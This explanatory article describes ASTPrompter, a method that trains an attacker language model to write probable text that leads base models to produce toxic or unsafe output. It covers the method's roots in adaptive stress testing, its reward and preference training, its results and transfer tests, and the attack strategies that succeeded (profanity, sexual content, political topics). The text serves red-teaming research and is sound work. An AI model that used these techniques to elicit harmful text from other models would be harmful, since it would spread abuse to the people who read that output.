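# ASTPrompter: red teaming language models as adaptive stress testing

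## Adaptive stress testing and the likelihood of a prompt

ASTPrompter is a method for training one language model to write text that leads a second model to produce harmful output, and to which the second model assigns a high probability. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Stanford University, first described it in a July 2024 preprint, *ASTPrompter*, which they revised in January and May 2025. The published version, by Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025), appeared that November in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing. The January version tested for toxicity, roughly the kind of rude or hostile comment that drives people out of a discussion, and scored it with a classifier called Detoxify. The May version tested for unsafe text more broadly and used a different classifier, Llama Guard, so harm scores from the two versions are not comparable.

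Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. Attacks on language models are usually prompts, and in automated red teaming a program, often another language model, writes them. The defender is the model under test, and its weights stay frozen. The attacker, which Hardy and colleagues call the adversary, is the model being trained to make the defender misbehave. The defenders in the main experiments are base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not yet tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests. An attack on a base model is therefore a passage that the model continues with harmful text.

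Most earlier automated methods scored a prompt only by the harm in the response. Nothing in that score keeps the search near ordinary language. Almost all strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are nonsense, but some of them trigger harmful continuations, and an optimizer will select those as readily as a sentence that somebody might write. Hardy and colleagues point to earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) that produced disfluent or nonsensical prompts, in one case despite an explicit reward for realism. Attackers built for dialogue produced more fluent prompts, but these read like deliberate attempts to break the model. A strange prompt that works proves that the failure exists, but it is poor evidence about whether anyone will run into it.

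### Finding the most probable failure

Engineers who test aircraft and cars in simulation had already faced this problem. In a simulator with enough randomness, some route to failure nearly always exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, causing a crash no driving system could avoid. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable crash, because a designer learns more from it than from an arbitrary one.

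The simulator holds the system under test and an environment around it. At each time step *t* the environment produces a disturbance *x*, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of direction. A probability model, *p(x | s)*, gives the likelihood of each disturbance when the simulation is in state *s*. The tester marks some set of states *E* as failures. AST then looks for the disturbances that solve

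$$
\text{maximize}\quad p(x_0\mid s_0)\cdot p(x_1\mid s_1)\cdots p(x_{T-1}\mid s_{T-1}) \quad\text{with}\quad s_T\in E .
$$

Here *T* is the step at which the run ends. The goal is to find the most probable path that ends in failure.

Lee and colleagues cast this search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for choosing actions in sequence. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. Here, the actions are the disturbances the tester chooses. A reinforcement learning algorithm can run the simulator repeatedly and learn which disturbances earn high reward. It treats the simulator as a black box, meaning that it works without a description of the internals of the system under test.

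The reward has three cases:

$$
r_t=\begin{cases}
R_E & \text{when the run has ended in a failure}\\
-d & \text{when the run has ended without one}\\
\log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{while the run goes on}
\end{cases}
$$

A run ends in a terminal state, either because the system failed or because time ran out. If the system failed, the learner receives a constant *R_E*, which is usually zero, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020). If the run ended without a failure, the learner loses *d*, the miss distance, which measures how far the run stayed from failing. This penalty guides the learner toward failures, since without it a near miss and a wide miss would earn the same final reward. At every other step, the learner receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent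 to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest sum is also the most probable.

The formula above follows the earlier AST papers. In the middle case, Hardy and colleagues' printed formula instead applies the distance reward to non-terminal states inside the failure set, which could not guide a search towards failure.

Suppose that *R_E* is zero and each run has three disturbances. A run with disturbances of probability 0.5 that misses by 800 feet scores about −2 − 800 = −802. A run that ends in a collision scores about −7 if its disturbances each have probability 0.1, and about −5 if they each have probability 0.2. Collisions therefore score higher than the miss, and more probable collisions score higher than less probable ones. This ordering holds only if the penalty for missing is large compared with the log-probabilities. The reward also doesn't depend on how bad a failure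 is, so once the search has found one, it can increase the reward only by making the path to failure more probable.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give two reasons for seeking the most likely failure in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. Finding it exposes a weakness that engineers can fix, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the global maximum, and Koren and colleagues concede that AST can settle on a local one.

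Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing for aircraft. It monitors nearby traffic and instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototype was compiled software whose internal state was hidden, so the search controlled the simulation by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The seeds determined the pilots' manoeuvres, and replaying them returned the simulation to any earlier point.

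The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues also ran plain random simulation on two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, and it found none. The encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then picked the worst manoeuvres it could find, so the 18 per cent does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. The algorithm may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

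In one of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot takes to respond to an instruction, so the one told to climb was below the other when it started climbing. In some three-aircraft cases, which were more serious, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, and they closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, which is decent evidence that the search finds real defects.

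Other near collisions happened only when a pilot suddenly climbed or descended into passing traffic. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots get. How well the method identifies the most likely failure depends on how accurately its model estimates likelihood, so Koren and colleagues list accurate models of every actor among the method's requirements.

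AST later moved from aircraft to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) then reported that, in practice, AST tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided and to find the same types of crash repeatedly. Building knowledge of driving into the search produced a wider range of failures. The basic reward has no term for variety, and an attacker that writes text could get stuck on one topic in the same way.

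### From airspace to text

Mykel Kochenderfer co-authored these AST papers as well as ASTPrompter, which keeps the earlier scheme almost intact. A test starts from a harmless piece of Reddit text. The attacker adds a continuation, the defender continues from there, and the two alternate for three turns.

| Part of AST | Collision avoidance | ASTPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and motion of the aircraft, plus the system's internal state | The text so far |
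| Tester's action | Pilots' manoeuvres, chosen through random seeds | The attacker's continuation |
| System under test | ACAS X prototype | The defender |
| Failure | Near mid-air collision | Harmful output, as judged by a classifier |
| Source of likelihoods | Statistical model of air traffic | The defender |

Failure is less clearly defined for text than for aircraft. Two aircraft are either within 500 feet of each other or not, whereas a classifier gives text a score between 0 and 1. Hardy and colleagues also count it as a failure when the attacker's passage and the defender's are harmless separately but harmful together.

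ASTPrompter mainly changes where the likelihoods come from. Lee and colleagues had a model of the environment for two-aircraft encounters, fitted to a large body of radar data from US airspace. Text has no obvious equivalent, because the model would have to cover everything a language model might be given. But a language model is itself a probability distribution over text, so ASTPrompter counts a continuation as likely if the defender would have been likely to write it. The argument for this choice is that a base model generates text autoregressively, producing one token at a time and taking its own output as input for the next. So the defender may well end up continuing a passage that it would probably write, even with no attacker present.

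In the earlier work, the system under test can be strictly a black box, as Moss and colleagues explain, while the environment has to supply the probabilities. In ASTPrompter the defender, which is the system under test, supplies them, so training the attacker requires the defender's token probabilities as well as its output. Hardy and colleagues use "black-box" to describe attacks on a model that was not used in training the attacker. The token probabilities measure how likely the defender is to write the passage, which may be very different from how likely a user is to type it.

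### What perplexity measures

Hardy and colleagues measure likelihood by perplexity. For a continuation *a* of *n* tokens that follows a text *s*, it is

$$
\mathrm{PPL}(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{defender}}(a_i\mid s,a_1,\ldots,a_{i-1})\right).
$$

Perplexity is lower when the defender assigns a passage's tokens higher probabilities. To calculate it, we average the logarithms of the defender's probabilities for each token given everything before it, flip the sign and exponentiate. If a passage has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The typical probability per token is the cube root of that, 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. Three tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, as in an even choice among four options, would give the same perplexity.

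In the May 2025 preprint, the defender is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The ASTPrompter attacker's text had a mean log perplexity of 3.667, compared with 4.415 for text from AdvPrompter, an earlier method that also trains a language model to write attacks. Exponentiating gives perplexities of about 39 and 83, a ratio of 2.1. Hardy and colleagues give the same figure in the published paper's abstract, where they describe their inputs as 2.1 times more likely to occur.

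That ratio is per token, and it compounds. Over a passage of 20 tokens, a difference of 0.748 in log perplexity becomes a factor of e^(0.748 × 20), or about three million, so "2.1 times more likely" greatly understates the gap between two whole passages of that length. Because the calculation uses averages, it describes typical passages, not any particular pair. ASTPrompter's attacks are likely only in comparison with other attacks. The untuned model's own continuations averaged a log perplexity of 3.067 in the same test, or a perplexity of about 21, which makes a typical 20-token passage of ordinary output about 160,000 times more probable than one from the ASTPrompter attacker.

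Averaging over tokens is a second, less obvious departure from AST. The original objective multiplies probabilities along the whole path, so every extra step lowers the product. Perplexity adjusts for length, so a 60-token passage and a 6-token passage with the same perplexity earn the same credit, although the defender is vastly less likely to produce the longer one word for word. ASTPrompter therefore looks for failures reached through text whose tokens are probable on average, rather than for the most probable path to failure.

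A prompt's likelihood is also different from its fluency and its realism. "I don't know. I don't know. I don't know. I don't know." is neither good prose nor something people really write, but it has low perplexity because a language model usually gives high probability to another repeat after the first few. "The librarian buttered four umbrellas before the eclipse" is fluent and grammatical but very unlikely. "can u move my thurs appt w dr okafor to 2:40" is realistic, the sort of message a clinic gets every day, but the abbreviations, the surname and the time all raise its perplexity. Hardy and colleagues also distinguish fluency from likelihood, and their data support the distinction. In the May 2025 preprint, attack prompts written by people had a mean log perplexity of 4.275, or a perplexity of about 72, more than three times that of the text the defender produced on its own.

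## How the attacker is trained

Hardy and colleagues train the attacker with a reward that adds the harm in an exchange to the likelihood of the attacker's text, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. The attacker writes two continuations of the same text, and training makes it more likely to write passages like the one with the higher reward.

### The reward

Suppose the attacker continues a text *s* with a passage *a* of *n* tokens, and the defender follows with its own passage *d*. The reward is

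$$
R(s,a,d)=\alpha\,H(d)+\zeta\,H(a,d)+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{defender}}(a_i\mid s,a_1,\ldots,a_{i-1}).
$$

*H* is a classifier's harm score, from 0 to 1. *H(d)* is the defender score, and *H(a, d)* is the combined score for the attacker's and defender's text together. The last term of the reward is the mean log-probability per token that the defender assigns to the attacker's text. This equals the negative log perplexity, so improbable text lowers the reward. The weights α, ζ and γ set how much each term counts, and γ is the perplexity weight.

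The defender score measures the failure the tester is looking for. The combined score detects exchanges that are harmful only as a whole, and it also gives the attacker a useful signal early in training. In the January 2025 preprint, only 2 to 3 per cent of defender outputs were harmful when an untuned model wrote the attacks. With the defender score alone, nearly every early attempt would earn the same harm reward, close to zero. The combined score also rises when the attacker's own passage is harmful, and a base model will often continue harmful text with more harmful text. Hardy and colleagues found that the attacks mostly stopped working without the combined score.

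The attacker can earn reward even when the defender's reply is harmless. At ζ = 0.5, a hostile passage followed by a polite reply can earn nearly half a point. The defender's score has twice that weight, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

The classifier up to January 2025 was Detoxify, which scores text without regard to who wrote it or for whom. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased towards profanity and poor at detecting hostility in polite language. Training against it can therefore encourage the attacker to swear. From May 2025, the classifier was Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. The training method did not have to change because it uses only the classifier's score, not its gradients.

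The perplexity weight can reverse a ranking. Here is an invented example with α = 1 and ζ = 0.5:

| | Defender score | Combined score | Log perplexity | Reward at γ = 0.25 | Reward at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6 | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| Text B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

Text A earns 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 for harm, and text B earns 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. At γ = 0.25 the perplexity penalties are 1.5 and 0.75, so B has the higher total reward. At γ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.6 and 0.3, and A has the higher total. The totals are equal at γ = 0.2. B's defender score of 0.4 is below the 0.5 that counts as a successful attack, so a large enough γ can give a failed attack in likely words a higher reward than a successful one in unlikely words.

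In the January 2025 preprint, Hardy and colleagues set α = 1, ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 so that the three parts would contribute roughly equally. They do not derive these values and leave a more principled choice to future work.

ASTPrompter argues that the sum behaves like the original AST reward. While the text is harmless, both harm scores stay near zero and only likelihood matters, as in AST before a run ends. Once the text turns harmful, the harm scores dominate, as the failure reward does at the end of an AST run. This is about right at γ = 0.1. The harm scores add up to at most 1.5, and it would take a difference of 15 in log perplexity to cancel that. Even choosing each token uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 gives a log perplexity of only 10.8. The argument is weaker for partial harm or a larger γ, as text A's lower reward shows.

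The reward for failure is constant in AST, but here it keeps growing as the harm scores rise above 0.5, so training keeps pushing the attacker toward text that the classifier scores higher. A higher score may mean that the text is more harmful, or only that the classifier is more certain.

### Growing a tree of conversations

Like a test, training starts from harmless Reddit text (the seed text). One example in the January 2025 preprint opens with "Mondays, am I right?" From there, a round goes as follows:

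1. The attacker writes two continuations of the text so far.
2. The defender continues each of them.
3. The reward scores both exchanges. The attacker passage with the higher reward becomes the preferred member of a pair, and the other becomes the dispreferred member.
4. Each of the two conversations, with the new passages added, becomes a starting text for step 1.

Both the preferred and the rejected conversation continue, so the first turn yields one preference pair, the second two and the third four. Three turns give seven pairs, from fourteen attacker passages and fourteen defender replies. Each further turn roughly doubles the amount of text to generate, and a five-turn tree would hold 31 pairs.

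Keeping the losing branch means the attacker also trains on conversations in which it has made little progress. It will face many of these in testing, where it must continue from whatever the defender wrote last. Both passages in a pair follow the same text, so an unusual seed cannot make one look better than the other.

The pseudocode in the January preprint ranks each pair by the reward for that turn alone. If a bland opening steers the conversation to a subject where the defender turns hostile two turns later, the opening gets no credit for that hostility. The attacker can learn to produce the passage that finally draws the hostile reply, because that passage does get credit, but the ranking does not favour the opening that made it possible. AST adds up rewards along the whole path, which makes it better suited to finding failures that take several turns to develop.

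The sampling also keeps the attacker away from gibberish. In the January version, Hardy and colleagues drew all text with nucleus sampling at 0.7, which at each step considers only the most probable tokens that together hold 70 per cent of the probability. They also used a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability further towards the most likely tokens. A strange string of tokens would rarely reach the classifier unless training had already made it probable. This helps keep the perplexity term within bounds, since a very improbable passage could in principle lower the reward without limit.

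### Learning from pairs

The pairs go into Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a training method that learns from two outputs and the knowledge of which is preferred. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Call the preferred passage *y⁺*, the dispreferred one *y⁻* and the text before them *x*. The method compares the attacker in training, π_θ, with a fixed reference copy from before training, π_ref:

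$$
h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},
\qquad
L=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 .
$$

*h* measures how far the attacker has shifted towards the preferred passage since training began, so it starts at zero. The loss *L* is smallest when *h* equals the target margin, 1/(2β). Hardy and colleagues used β = 0.01 in January 2025, so the target is 50 and the loss for a pair starts at 2,500. If *h* goes above 50, the loss rises again, and training pushes *h* back down.

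A margin of 50 means multiplying the odds of the preferred passage over the other by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. That sounds absurd, but log-probabilities add up over tokens. Two passages of 20 tokens reach the target if the log-probability of each preferred token rises by 1.25 on average and that of each dispreferred token falls by as much, a factor of about 3.5 either way. This is still a loose leash. At β = 0.1 the target would be only 5. (The January preprint describes the permitted drift as linear in β. By the formula it is inversely proportional to β, so a smaller β allows more of it.)

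The loss constrains only the gap in probability between the two passages, so it can go down even if both become less probable, as long as the dispreferred one's probability falls faster. In many of the January runs, the attacker began as a copy of the defender, so the reference model and the defender were the same network. In those runs, the reference model in the loss and the perplexity term in the reward both favour text the defender would have written. The reference model does this by limiting the attacker's drift from the defender, and the perplexity term does it by ranking such text higher.

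IPO also ignores the size of the reward difference, so a pair whose rewards differ by 0.01 has the same target margin as a pair whose rewards differ by 1. This matters a good deal early in training. At the 2.7 per cent harm rate of untuned GPT-2 against itself, fourteen defender replies contain about 0.4 harmful ones on average, so most trees contain none. The harm scores in those trees barely differ, and perplexity will often decide which passage is preferred. The attacker then learns mainly to write more probable text, and the push towards it is as strong as the push from a successful attack.

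A fixed set of pairs from the untuned attacker would never get past this stage. Methods such as IPO usually work from a fixed set, and Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, class IPO as an offline method, meaning that it draws no new responses from the model during training. Hardy and colleagues instead run it online. In their pseudocode, the attacker updates its weights on the pairs from one tree and then grows the next tree with the new weights, so the comparisons reflect what it currently writes. As harmful replies become more common, more pairs compare a successful attack with a failed one, and later pairs compare two successful attacks. The January runs lasted 10,000 steps with eight pairs per step, or 80,000 pairs altogether.

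Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the IPO loss has a single best solution when the pairs come from a fixed distribution that covers everything the reference model could write. ASTPrompter trains online, so its distribution of pairs changes as the attacker improves, and nucleus sampling leaves out many passages that the reference model could produce. The proof as it stands therefore doesn't apply to ASTPrompter. The training may still work, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

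### Why IPO and not DPO

Hardy and colleagues say in the January 2025 preprint that they chose IPO over Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the better-known way to learn from pairs, because DPO assumes that a single objective ranks the pairs, whereas IPO needs only a correct ranking within each pair. They consider IPO a better fit for a reward with several objectives.

Having several terms in the reward is a weak reason to choose IPO over DPO, because ASTPrompter adds the terms into one number before it ranks any pairs. That number determines the order of every pair in the tree, so for DPO's purposes there is a single objective. Separate objectives could cause trouble if, for example, one judge ranked some pairs by harm and another ranked others by likelihood. Text A might then beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and no single set of scores can reproduce that cycle. IPO can handle such cycles,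 and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues include one among their tests, but a weighted sum of scores does not produce them.

Their own argument for IPO is that DPO can overfit. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score and makes the probability of preferring one output to another depend on the difference between their scores. If one output always wins, the difference must be infinite to give a probability of 1. DPO's best solution then gives the losing output a probability of zero, however strongly the user penalizes departures from the reference model. Small datasets can produce the same effect by chance. If people prefer one output 80 per cent of the time and the dataset records a single comparison, that output will probably appear to win every time.

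ASTPrompter's pairs are of this kind. The passage with the higher reward wins regardless of the margin, and the attacker will rarely write the same two passages again. The defender's replies involve chance, so a rerun could sometimes reverse the result, but the training data record only one outcome. IPO was therefore a sensible choice, and the original paper gives a better reason for it than Hardy and colleagues do.

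It is unclear how much IPO helped. In the simplest example that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through, there are two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the first is always preferred. DPO ends up giving the preferred output all the probability, whatever the value of β (which they write as τ). IPO gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/(2β))), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the value in ASTPrompter, the probability is indistinguishable from 1, so IPO has no advantage over DPO in this example. IPO restrains training more on text, where the margin is spread over many tokens, but β = 0.01 still uses little of the restraint that IPO offers.

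The experiments in the original IPO paper don't settle the question either. They involve three or four possible outputs and no language model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave larger tests to future work. The January ablations of ASTPrompter remove parts of the reward and of the training data, but none replaces IPO with DPO.

### Weak supervision

Up to January 2025, training replaced the attacker's own pairs half the time with pairs from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts for testing how readily language models produce toxic text. Hardy and colleagues call this weak supervision. Like the combined score, it addressed the scarcity of reward, in this case by giving the attacker examples of text that draws harmful replies while its own attempts still almost never did. The January attacker still worked without it, though less well.

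The main text of the May 2025 preprint no longer describes the procedure, but its appendix still lists a weak supervision probability of 0.5. This setting may be left over from the earlier version, or the May attackers may also have trained on the borrowed pairs. The preprint doesn't make clear which. The answer affects how much can be credited to the tree search, because attackers trained on those pairs would have learned partly from prompts that other researchers had already collected, rather than from Reddit seeds and the reward alone.

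## What the experiments found

Hardy and colleagues started their conversations from 3,103 Reddit texts, filtered to exclude harmful ones, and kept some for testing. Each conversation ran for three turns, with a base model as the defender. The success rate is the share of defender passages with a harm score above 0.5.

The main result in the May 2025 preprint comes from a single run of the whole procedure, with one random seed. Results from this kind of training can vary between runs, so differences of a percentage point or two between methods mean very little.

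### The competing attacks

The simplest baseline used an untuned model to write the attacker's part. Its success rate measures how often these conversations turn harmful without a trained attacker.

The fine-tuned baseline was trained on ordinary next-word prediction using *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the same public collection that supplied the pairs for weak supervision. *RealToxicityPrompts* took 25,000 web sentences from each of four bands of toxicity and used their openings, about 12 tokens long on average, as prompts. Of these openings, 77,272 were non-toxic and 21,744 toxic. A model that imitates this data learns to write somewhat nastier web text than usual, but its training doesn't include the defender's responses. It is therefore a fairly weak baseline for comparison with an attacker that trains on those responses.

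The human-written prompts came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD). In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers chatted with a bot and tried to goad it into unsafe replies, often by using unsafe language or asking inappropriate questions. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) puts the dataset at about 5,800 dialogues and 79,000 utterances, 40 per cent of them marked offensive. Hardy and colleagues replayed these dialogues to the defender, using one turn as the first prompt, two as the second and three as the third. The crowdworkers were responding to a different bot, so their later remarks weren't replies to what Llama wrote.

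AdvPrompter was tested even further from its original purpose. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to add a short suffix to a harmful instruction, such as "as part of a lecture", so that a chat model would comply instead of refusing. Training favours suffixes that make a chosen compliant reply more likely and penalizes text to which a separate base model assigns low probability. A harmless Reddit comment contains no such instruction, and a base model has no trained refusal to overcome. AdvPrompter's score in this test is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on chat models.

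### The result on Llama-3.1-8B

The May 2025 preprint gives these figures, with Llama-3.1-8B as the defender and Llama Guard as the judge:

| Attack | Mean log perplexity | Success rate | Combined score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter (γ = 0.25) | 3.667 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 3.527 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.415 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| BAD prompts | 4.275 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
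| Untuned model | 3.067 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

(The preprint's table has the citations for AdvPrompter and BAD the wrong way round. If the rows were swapped too, it would matter little, since both attacks used less probable text than ASTPrompter and had far less success.)

In the published abstract, Hardy and colleagues report a 2.1-fold gain in likelihood and a success rate 5.1 times higher, but the two ratios compare ASTPrompter with different competitors. The success ratio is relative to the fine-tuned baseline, the most successful of the four. The table gives 39.0/7.4, or 5.3, which is close to the abstract's figure. The fine-tuned baseline's text was slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's, by a factor of about 1.15 per token. The likelihood ratio is relative to AdvPrompter, whose text was the least probable of all.

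ASTPrompter also had 6.8 times AdvPrompter's success rate, so it beat that method on both likelihood and success. It succeeded five times as often as the fine-tuned baseline, though its text was slightly less likely. The second comparison is probably more informative, because the two attackers wrote text of similar probability. Two of the four baselines wrote more probable text than ASTPrompter, so Hardy and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude in the preprint that their method beats every baseline on likelihood as well as success.

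The scoring also favored ASTPrompter because Llama Guard was used both to compute its training reward and to score the test, while none of the baselines trained against Llama Guard. Some of the gap may therefore come from text that Llama Guard in particular rates as unsafe. Scores from a second classifier or from people would help measure how much of the gap this explains.

The January 2025 preprint contains a result less favourable to ASTPrompter on the same model. With Detoxify as the judge, ASTPrompter had a success rate of 8.0 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for the fine-tuned baseline, although ASTPrompter's text was more probable. In both versions, the more successful of these two attackers wrote the less probable text.

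The change of classifier is the most likely reason for the reversal. In the earlier version, Hardy and colleagues noted that harmful text from Llama was often implicit, with no slurs or swearing. One of their examples is a discussion of religion that drifts into justifying fear of Muslims. Detoxify tends to miss such text, so eliciting it would have added little to the attacker's reward in training or its score in the test. The perplexity weight can't explain the improvement, because it was 0.1 in the January settings and 0.25 in the May result, and a larger weight should make attacks less successful. The two versions may differ in other ways, so scoring a single model with both classifiers would be a better test than comparing the preprints.

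### Attackers that write toxic text themselves

Hardy and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time in the January preprint, with GPT-2 as both attacker and defender. These are the mean scores under Detoxify:

| Reward | Mean defender score | Mean log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.331 | 3.095 |
| Without the perplexity term | 0.736 | 3.971 |

Without the perplexity term, the defender score more than doubled, and the attacker's text became 2.4 times less probable per token. In the example that Hardy and colleagues print, the conversation quickly turns into a list of sexual terms and swear words. The perplexity term therefore makes the attacker's text more probable, as intended, but it also makes the attack much less successful. Detoxify's bias towards profanity probably exaggerates that drop in success.

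Removing the combined score instead lowered the mean defender score to 0.051. The combined score may have provided a necessary early training signal, or the attacker may have succeeded with it mainly by writing toxic text itself, which the score rewards.

The May results suggest that the attacker's text matters a good deal. With ASTPrompter, 57.1 per cent of exchanges were harmful as a whole, but the defender's part was harmful by itself in only 39.0 per cent. So in at least 18 of every 100 exchanges, the classifier rated the text harmful only when the attacker's passage was included. With the untuned model, the rate for whole exchanges was slightly lower than the rate for the defender's part alone.

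A base model that continues abuse with more abuse has failed, but that failure is less surprising than hostility in response to an innocent remark, and a developer could catch many such cases by screening the input for abuse. The attacks that Hardy and colleagues describe include both abusive and innocent remarks. Three common strategies were profanity, sexual content (often violent), and politics, including Russia, Donald Trump, abortion and gun control. In one example, the attacker brought up the hacking of Democratic Party emails, and the conversation became highly toxic within three turns, while the untuned model's conversation stayed harmless.

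The political attacks are much closer to what adaptive stress testing is meant to find, because people often discuss these subjects without meaning to provoke anyone. The overall success rate counts them together with attacks that open with abuse. A success rate for only the attacker passages that the classifier labels harmless would separate the two, and would probably be well below 39 per cent.

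### Probable prompts and successful prompts

Two findings about perplexity seem to contradict each other. Hardy and colleagues found that attackers trained with a lower perplexity weight γ succeeded more often but wrote less probable text. Yet when they sorted each method's prompts by perplexity, the more probable prompts succeeded more often, both for ASTPrompter and for the baselines.

Both findings can be true because one compares different attackers and the other compares prompts from the same attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of a cautious attacker's prompts are probable. Its probable prompts succeed 40 per cent of the time and its improbable ones 10 per cent, so 34 per cent succeed overall. Only 30 per cent of a more aggressive attacker's prompts are probable. Its probable prompts succeed 80 per cent of the time and its improbable ones 50 per cent, so 59 per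 cent succeed overall. Both attackers succeed more often with probable prompts, but the aggressive attacker has the higher overall rate despite writing fewer of them.

It is less clear why probable prompts do better within each method. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to sample them. That would explain why there are more of them, but not why a larger share succeed. They also cite earlier work in which simple instructions made the best prompts. That work may be relevant, although these attacks are not instructions.

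The three-turn format is another possible explanation. Once the defender has written something hostile, further hostility is easy to predict, so the attacker's next hostile passage gets a low perplexity. The defender is also likely to stay hostile. In such a conversation, an earlier success causes both the low perplexity and the next success, and the prompt's probability may contribute nothing. Looking at first turns alone would remove this effect.

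Hardy and colleagues conclude that optimizing only one of the two aims makes attacks less effective. If "effective" means successful, their GPT-2 experiment contradicts this, since the attacker without the perplexity term had by far the higher defender score. The term does not produce more failures, so the case for using it has to rest on the value of finding likely ones.

### Attacking other models

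An attack that works on only one model might exploit some quirk of that model. In the May preprint, Hardy and colleagues tested attackers built from four base models against each of the same four as defenders. The others, besides Llama-3.1-8B, were Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, Qwen-7B from Alibaba, and TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. These are the mean defender scores:

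| Attacker | Against Llama | Against Mistral | Against Qwen | Against TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.701 | 0.758 | 0.705 | 0.661 |
| Qwen | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.245 |
| Llama | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.223 |
| TinyLlama | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.066 |

The scores depend almost entirely on the attacker. Mistral scores 0.66 to 0.76 as the attacker, Llama and Qwen score 0.21 to 0.25, and TinyLlama scores 0.06 to 0.07, whichever model defends. Attackers also gain very little from facing the model they were built from. The attacks transfer, as Hardy and colleagues report, but the pattern suggests that the attackers learned to write text that almost any base model will continue harmfully. Toxic text would have that effect. Such uniform scores are a little disappointing for a method that is supposed to find the weaknesses of a particular system.

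(Llama's score against itself is 0.227 here and 0.425 in the main result, and its log perplexity is also lower, at 3.170 instead of 3.667. A larger perplexity weight in the transfer test would account for both differences.)

Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral made the best attacker because its pretraining, unlike that of the Llama-based models, lacked safety measures such as content filtering. If so, Mistral should also be easy to provoke, but it is no easier than the others. Averaged over the four attackers, the defender score is 0.310 for Mistral, 0.307 for Llama, 0.315 for Qwen and 0.299 for TinyLlama. Unfiltered training data might still help a model write attacks without making it a weaker defender, but such a one-sided effect would be odd.

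The explanation would make more sense if the attacker and defender labels in the preprint's table were swapped, with Mistral as the easy target. But the perplexity figures are evidence against a swap, because it would mean that TinyLlama predicts Llama's text slightly better than Mistral, a larger model, does. With the labels as printed, Mistral predicts it better, as one would expect.

TinyLlama is another problem for the explanation. It uses Llama's architecture but not its training data, so Meta's filtering cannot have made it a poor attacker. It also did very well in the January preprint, with a defender score of 0.878 under Detoxify. An attacker that relied on swearing could score high with Detoxify and low with Llama Guard, but one trained on Llama Guard's scores should have learned to write something else. TinyLlama's later scores are about the same as the untuned attacker's 0.062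 in the main test, so its training may have failed. Hardy and colleagues do not explain the contrast. Repeating the run with other random seeds would be an easy first check.

### Training GPT-2 on the attacks

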